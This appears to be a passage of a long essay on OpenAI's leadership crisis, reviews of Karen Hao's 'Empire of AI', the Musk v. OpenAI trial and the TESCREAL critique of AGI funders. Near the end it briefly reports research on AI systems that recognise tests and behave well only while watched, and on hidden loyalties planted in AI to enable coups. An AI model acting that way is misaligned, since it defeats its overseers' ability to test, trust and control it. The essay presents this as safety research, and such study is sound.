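Empires took resources that belonged to other people. Hao argues that AI companies do the same with the writing and art they use as training data, and with land, minerals, energy and water. She reports the case of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, where residents spent years resisting a data centre that would have drawn on their drinking water.

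They also exploited labour. Hao interviewed content moderators in Kenya who suffered psychological trauma from reading toxic material, which they labelled so that OpenAI could train its filters to block it. Transformer's reviewer, who was mostly critical, thought these passages showed Hao at her best.

The third point is control of knowledge. AI companies employ or fund a large share of the field's researchers, so they can influence what the public learns about their products. Hao's example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

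Finally, empires claimed to be improving the people they ruled. Hao sees the same claim in OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, writes in its summary that "naked power finds the ideology to cloak itself". OpenAI's founders first promised to share their research openly, as a counterweight to Google, but its leaders later invoked the mission to justify secrecy and enormous fundraising.

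Hao's examples suggest she thinks another chief executive would have behaved the same as Altman, or nearly so. Google, which Altman has never run, was responsible for both the data centre in Cerrillos and the decision about Gebru. On her theory, OpenAI under Murati would have needed the same data, cheap labour and electricity. Her chapters on the firing, however, are about Altman's dishonesty, and a reader could believe them entirely while rejecting the comparison with empires.

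Many reviewers found the comparison excessive. Transformer objected to Hao likening the AI boom to the cotton gin, which intensified slavery, and thought such parallels risked trivialising the history. Hao concedes that AI companies don't use the violence that colonial powers did. That is a large concession, because empires took land and labour by violence. The parallel works better as a description of who gains and who loses. Reformed Journal (2026) was more favourable, and read the book as mainly about OpenAI's belief that ordinary rules don't apply to it.

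Transformer also criticised Hao for dismissing AGI on the grounds that nobody can define intelligence, even though OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do. This objection has grown stronger as AI has improved. Hao could also have used OpenAI's definition in her own argument, since a company that could automate most valuable work would have more power than the one she describes.

Altman responded on X before either book came out, saying that OpenAI had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and a forthcoming one by Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, particularly when some people were intent on twisting things, but that these two authors were trying. He didn't name Hao or identify any errors.

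### The water error

Hao's book contained a serious error in its example of resource extraction. She wrote that the data centre in Cerrillos could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the figure in 2025. Hao (2025) confirmed that it was wrong and published a correction that December.

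The mistake began with a Chilean government document that gave residential water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, a unit 1,000 times larger. Read as litres, the figures would have meant that each resident used about a sixth of a litre a day, less than a glass. Hao accepted responsibility and acknowledged the criticism that a sense check would have caught the error.

Her corrected calculation starts from 169 litres a second, the most that Google would have been permitted to draw, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. That is 1.045 times the roughly 5.10 billion litres that residents used in 2019. According to the revised sentence, the data centre could use more water than the whole population.

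In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley estimated actual use at about 0.22 times the city's. Most of the remaining gap comes from Hao's choice to use the permitted maximum. She defends it by saying that scientists disagree about what discount to apply and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Both points are fair, but they support a claim about how much water Google could take. A lower number would better estimate how much it probably would have taken.

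Hao also changed her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" over a trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The correct word was "use", because some of the water that data centres and power stations withdraw returns to its source.

The remaining claim is about a local dispute over a large share of a district's drinking water. That is much less than the original claim, and it weakens Hao's case that AI companies take resources on an imperial scale. The reporting on Kenyan workers and on the firing doesn't depend on the water claim.

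### The 2024 review

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 and announced the board's full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had accurately described their reasons and had acted within their discretion, but that they had rushed, warned no key stakeholders and given Altman no chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

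That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal, and being unable to believe what he says is an obvious reason to do so. The summary also doesn't assess the alleged false statements individually. OpenAI did not release the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers made of those statements.

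WilmerHale also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. That finding can be consistent with the complaints about safety approvals, because a director can object to a false statement about an approval without thinking the model is dangerous.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The evidence became much more public in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose, and he wanted the court to remove Altman.

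Former colleagues repeated under oath what Hagey and Hao had reported. Murati said in taped testimony that she had worried about Altman telling one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Musk's lawyers cited comments from eight witnesses who questioned Altman's honesty. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reported that trial documents also revealed his investments in companies that work with OpenAI, raising questions about conflicts of interest. Altman rejected the accusations and called himself honest.

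Sutskever's testimony deserves some weight because it went against his financial interest. He confirmed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to the Miami Herald. He had also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had founded a competing AI company.

Testimony at the trial also described Musk's early attempt to gain control of OpenAI, which would have been an alternative to Altman's leadership. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and Sutskever recalled that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". If Musk had won that argument, OpenAI might have had a controlling founder, as SpaceX does now.

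On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Altman kept his job, and the trial ended without a finding on whether he had told the truth.

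### Why the board lost

One explanation is that Altman had become impossible to remove. The directors used their legal right to dismiss him, and three of the four lost their seats. Mowshowitz concludes that Altman now effectively controls OpenAI, and that his old assurance that the board could fire him means very little in practice.

The other explanation is money. At the time, OpenAI was nearing a deal that would value it at nearly $90 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ciao00 reposted in *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*. The deal would have let employees sell shares, so those about to become rich had good reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty. Microsoft's job offers then made the threat to quit believable, because employees who left would still have had salaries.

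Microsoft did not need Altman to be at OpenAI, however. When its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would join Microsoft, he also said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's new leaders. Nadella was protecting Microsoft's investment, and he might have done that whether Altman joined Microsoft or returned to OpenAI.

Money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour either. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity, and he switched sides to save the company. The employees' shares might also have kept much of their value under a successor they trusted. Murati was the obvious candidate, but the directors lost her support within days because they wouldn't explain why they had fired Altman. If they had shown her and Microsoft the evidence beforehand, the firing might have held.

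Money and the board's mistakes therefore explain the events better than the idea that nobody could have removed Altman. He beat the directors because investors and staff sided with him, and he has never had to overcome opposition from all three groups. His position depends on staff and investors continuing to think they are better off with him, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk can keep their shareholder votes even if their employees lose confidence in them.

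Altman's position is still stronger than it was before the firing. Any directors who want to remove him will know what happened to the ones who fired him, and they will have to win over the staff and Microsoft before they vote.

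## The argument that billionaires' beliefs drive the AI race

Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who now argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, with getting "many of us interested in AGI". He also called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think influences like this explain the AI race better than any chief executive's character. In an April 2024 First Monday paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, they argue that a group of rich men fund the race to AGI because of their beliefs about humanity's future.

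Torres and Gebru both have a history with the people they criticise. Torres spent about ten years in these circles, working largely on AI safety, and now calls themself an "ardent apostate". Gebru explained her motive at the event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* For years she could ignore effective altruists because they were on the fringe of her field. Then their money helped build companies such as Anthropic, and she came to feel they were stopping her from doing her job.

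### Seven movements

The acronym began as shorthand for explanations repeated throughout early drafts, for instance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement and had helped to found longtermism. These short definitions mostly follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea |
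|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become cleverer and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman" |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespans can grow without limit, and free markets will get us there |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
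| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to making AI turn out well |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Rationalism and effective altruism are communities with websites, conferences and salaried staff, whereas longtermism is an ethical claim that a person could accept without joining any community.

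Much of the alarm about longtermism comes from its arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would be worth 10⁴⁰ lives on average, while about eight billion people are alive today. Torres fears that anyone who takes such calculations seriously could justify almost any harm to living people.

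Ozy Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that philosophers mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI think the danger is large and near. Brennan is a rationalist and so belongs to one of the groups being criticised, but the logic is correct. A one in ten chance that AI kills everyone alive would mean 800 million expected deaths, without counting anybody unborn, so the dispute is about whether the one in ten estimate is right.

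### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing transhumanism back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that would alter people directly with technology instead of controlling who has children.

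Critics link these beliefs to AI through people such as Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to him, later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

They then argue that the movements share a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse, in which AGI will either bring immortality and end suffering or kill everyone. Both stories can justify building it. If AGI will bring paradise, delay is cruel, and if it might end the world, careful people should build it before careless ones do. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper that adopts the argument, also holds that fear of apocalypse spurs believers to try to build AGI first. This fits Anthropic rather well. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and then built a competitor.

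The evidence for these claims comes from the movements' own writings, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. On an Extropian mailing list in 1996, for example, leading figures ranked races by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom's list of risks to humanity's future included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. Much later, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an average IQ.

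Much of this history is sound, but an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true or what the people who hold it now want. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, has linked to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Researchers in AI ethics use correlation, an idea Galton worked out, to show that software discriminates, and nobody thinks this makes them eugenicists.

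Gebru and Torres can reply that they have found the old prejudices as well as a historical link to the people who held them. The scoring scheme is good evidence of those prejudices, at least in one organisation at one time, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI or Google trains large models.

Torres also rejects the defence that transhumanists would leave enhancement to individual choice. Torres thinks a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could well happen if, say, employers came to expect enhanced staff, but it is a prediction about a future technology and doesn't explain today's spending.

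### Following the money

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists eight current and former billionaires who hold these beliefs or share the vision of the future behind them. Altman, Musk and Thiel are the best known. The others are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, and Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both made their money in cryptocurrency. According to Jaiswal, the eight have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

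The individual sums that Globaia takes from the paper are much smaller. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz funds, later added $30 million. Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic. With one further grant, these sums come to about $1.5 billion. Two thirds of that total is the OpenAI pledge, toward which Musk paid $38 million.

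Some of the links are weak. Globaia also lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's company, but the money was not an investment in xAI. It went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises the company.

The early money still mattered. In 2010 DeepMind had no product, and few ordinary investors would have funded it. Demis Hassabis, another of its founders, approached Thiel at his mansion after a conference on the singularity, and Thiel, Musk and Tallinn all became backers. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, most of it from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Without investors who held these beliefs, both companies would have started later or smaller, if at all.

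Not all the money went to companies, however. One of the largest gifts by anyone on the list went to a group that campaigns against the race these gifts are supposed to explain. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, Politico reported. Gebru and Torres place this institute in the bundle. The Future of Life Institute (2025) complained that AI development was heading towards "potentially uncontrollable AGI" instead of trustworthy tools that people can control, and it asked for legally binding safety standards.

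### One creed or several

Andreessen is the clearest example of the difficulty. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, a passage that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that hold humanity back, which sets him against both Yudkowsky and Gebru. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund research and campaigns about the dangers Andreessen dismisses. After a man attacked Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

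Torres calls the disagreement between accelerationists and doomers a family dispute. Torres argues that both groups want a future of digital minds spread across the galaxy, but differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way. Andreessen once put "TESCREALIST" in his Twitter profile, though he may have meant it as a joke.

Brennan accepts part of this. People in Silicon Valley share assumptions that an outsider can learn something from, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, not to bring immortality or extinction.

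The disagreement between billionaires matters most to anyone deciding what to do about AI. A theory that covers both someone who wants no limits on AI and someone who funds the design of such limits can't be used to predict what the next billionaire will do with his money.

The label is also easy to apply to people because of what they write about and whom they cite. According to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru tweeted in May 2023 that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle because he had written about rogue AI and cited people like Bostrom.

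Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He added that Gebru and Torres discourage serious discussion by attacking critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is new, that more people are using it, and that such a dangerous movement is a good reason to be upset, but this doesn't answer Lazar's point about the history.

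Torres went further in a 2025 interview with Jacobin, saying that the Silicon Valley figures are all "pro-extinctionist" because the utopia they want is for posthumans. The interviewer, Doug Henwood, brought up Musk's description of humans as a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" and Thiel's hesitation when a journalist asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. Torres agreed that both fitted the pattern. But Musk's remark could equally have been a warning. Thiel eventually answered yes to the journalist, and Torres acknowledges that Thiel wants to live forever in his own body.

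Brennan finds the word absurd for Yudkowsky, whom they call one of the most "anti-death people" they have met. Part of the quarrel is about whether a person would survive having their mind uploaded to a computer. Torres and Yudkowsky agree on much else, including that the race to AGI is likely to end in human extinction and should stop.

### Belief or profit

On Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres said that profit is enough to explain most companies, such as an oil company, but is half the explanation or less for AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested because they expected to make billions, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had been thinking about superintelligence before there was any money in it. Without the ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now."

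The argument is plausible for 2010 and 2015, but the business is now much larger. All the money Anthropic raised in its first year would now pay for about 17 days of the computing power it rents from SpaceX. Few of the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 are likely to have done so because they wanted to settle the galaxy. None of the eight billionaires runs Google, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, yet all four companies have spent heavily on the same technology. AI Now's account, in which companies pursue growth whoever is in charge, explains this better.

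OpenAI's history also suggests that financial interests can outweigh beliefs. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, had ties to effective altruism. Whatever part those ties played in the firing, a large corporate investor and employees with shares to sell brought him back. The administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange likewise treated his stake in Anthropic as ordinary property, selling it in 2024 to repay the exchange's customers.

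Beliefs probably matter most at companies where one person controls the shareholder vote. A chief executive who answers to shareholders can pursue a grand vision of humanity's future only while it looks profitable. Musk, who has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", can keep spending SpaceX's money on his vision after other investors have lost patience. Gebru and Torres's theory therefore explains SpaceX's behavior better than Microsoft's.

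People inside the companies have mixed motives. In an interview that Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the journalist Jasmine Sun described AI builders motivated by real optimism, a sense that the technology is coming regardless, fear of falling into a "permanent underclass", or a wish to create humanity's successor. Only the last motive sounds much like TESCREAL, and the fear of an underclass is about money.

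### Systems with no set purpose

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their claims about eugenics. They argue in the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

The makers of software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can test it on patients whose diagnosis is known, count the cases it misses, and repeat the test on different machines and age groups. They can also tell hospitals not to use it for other conditions, such as broken legs. A model that will answer any question has no defined set of uses, so no set of tests can cover them all. In 2022, Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". It withdrew the public demo after three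 days because users had got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

Companies can still test a general model for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, and a hospital can test one on the single job it wants done. These tests are useful, but they don't show that the model is safe in uses nobody thought of. A company that releases the model to everyone claims, at least implicitly, that it is safe in those uses too.

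Some AI safety researchers agree about the limits of testing. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues wrote in Science that governance should address "the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested." They give a different reason, which is that a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Gebru had assigned Bengio to the bundle, but here he supports something close to her conclusion.

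Gebru and Torres want researchers to build narrow, well-specified systems instead. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue containing their paper, gave Hendrix the example of a tool that diagnoses disease and does nothing else. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Gebru proposed that small organisations, such as those working on languages with little written data, pool their resources to challenge Big Tech.

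Such organisations already struggle to raise money. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. Research at the time found that the large models performed poorly in those languages. The models may do better now, which would hurt Lesan's business without making them easier to test.

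Narrow tools also have a drawback. People pay for a general model's ability to take on jobs that nobody planned for. Brennan goes much further and accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting Torres's earlier call to "slow down or completely halt" innovation. Torres told Hendrix that harsh criticism can help a technology deliver its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with that earlier call. Gebru, who builds these systems for a living, is an odd target for the accusation.

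### Safety researchers who fear a seizure of power

The most serious charge Gebru and Torres make against AI safety in the paper is that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies pose as guardians of humanity's future "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability." Meanwhile, the Kenyan workers who helped train OpenAI's filters earned as little as $1.32 an hour.

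A year later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, three researchers from the tradition under attack, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long warning about centralised power. They wrote it at Forethought, a research group where William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and a leading longtermist, also works. They point out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, and that AI that does their work would remove this check.

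Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. The head of a company or government could deploy AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against such uses, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the strongest systems.

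An anti-monopoly campaigner could agree with most of that. It is also relevant to the OpenAI staff's threat to quit in 2023, which helped Altman return. If AI had been doing their jobs, that threat would have had no force, and neither would a threat to leave over something he had done.

*AI-Enabled Coups* makes it hard to argue that safety research as a whole serves centralisation. It doesn't refute Gebru and Torres's complaint, which is about how companies use the language of safety, whatever the researchers intend. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would control AGI and responded by starting another company to build it, which shows that even a warning about concentrated power can become a reason to join the race.

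Some safety measures also concentrate power. Keeping a dangerous model secret stops criminals from using it, but leaves it with the few insiders Davidson and colleagues worry about. Their proposal to share access with several parties would reduce that danger, but each added party is another place the model could be stolen from.
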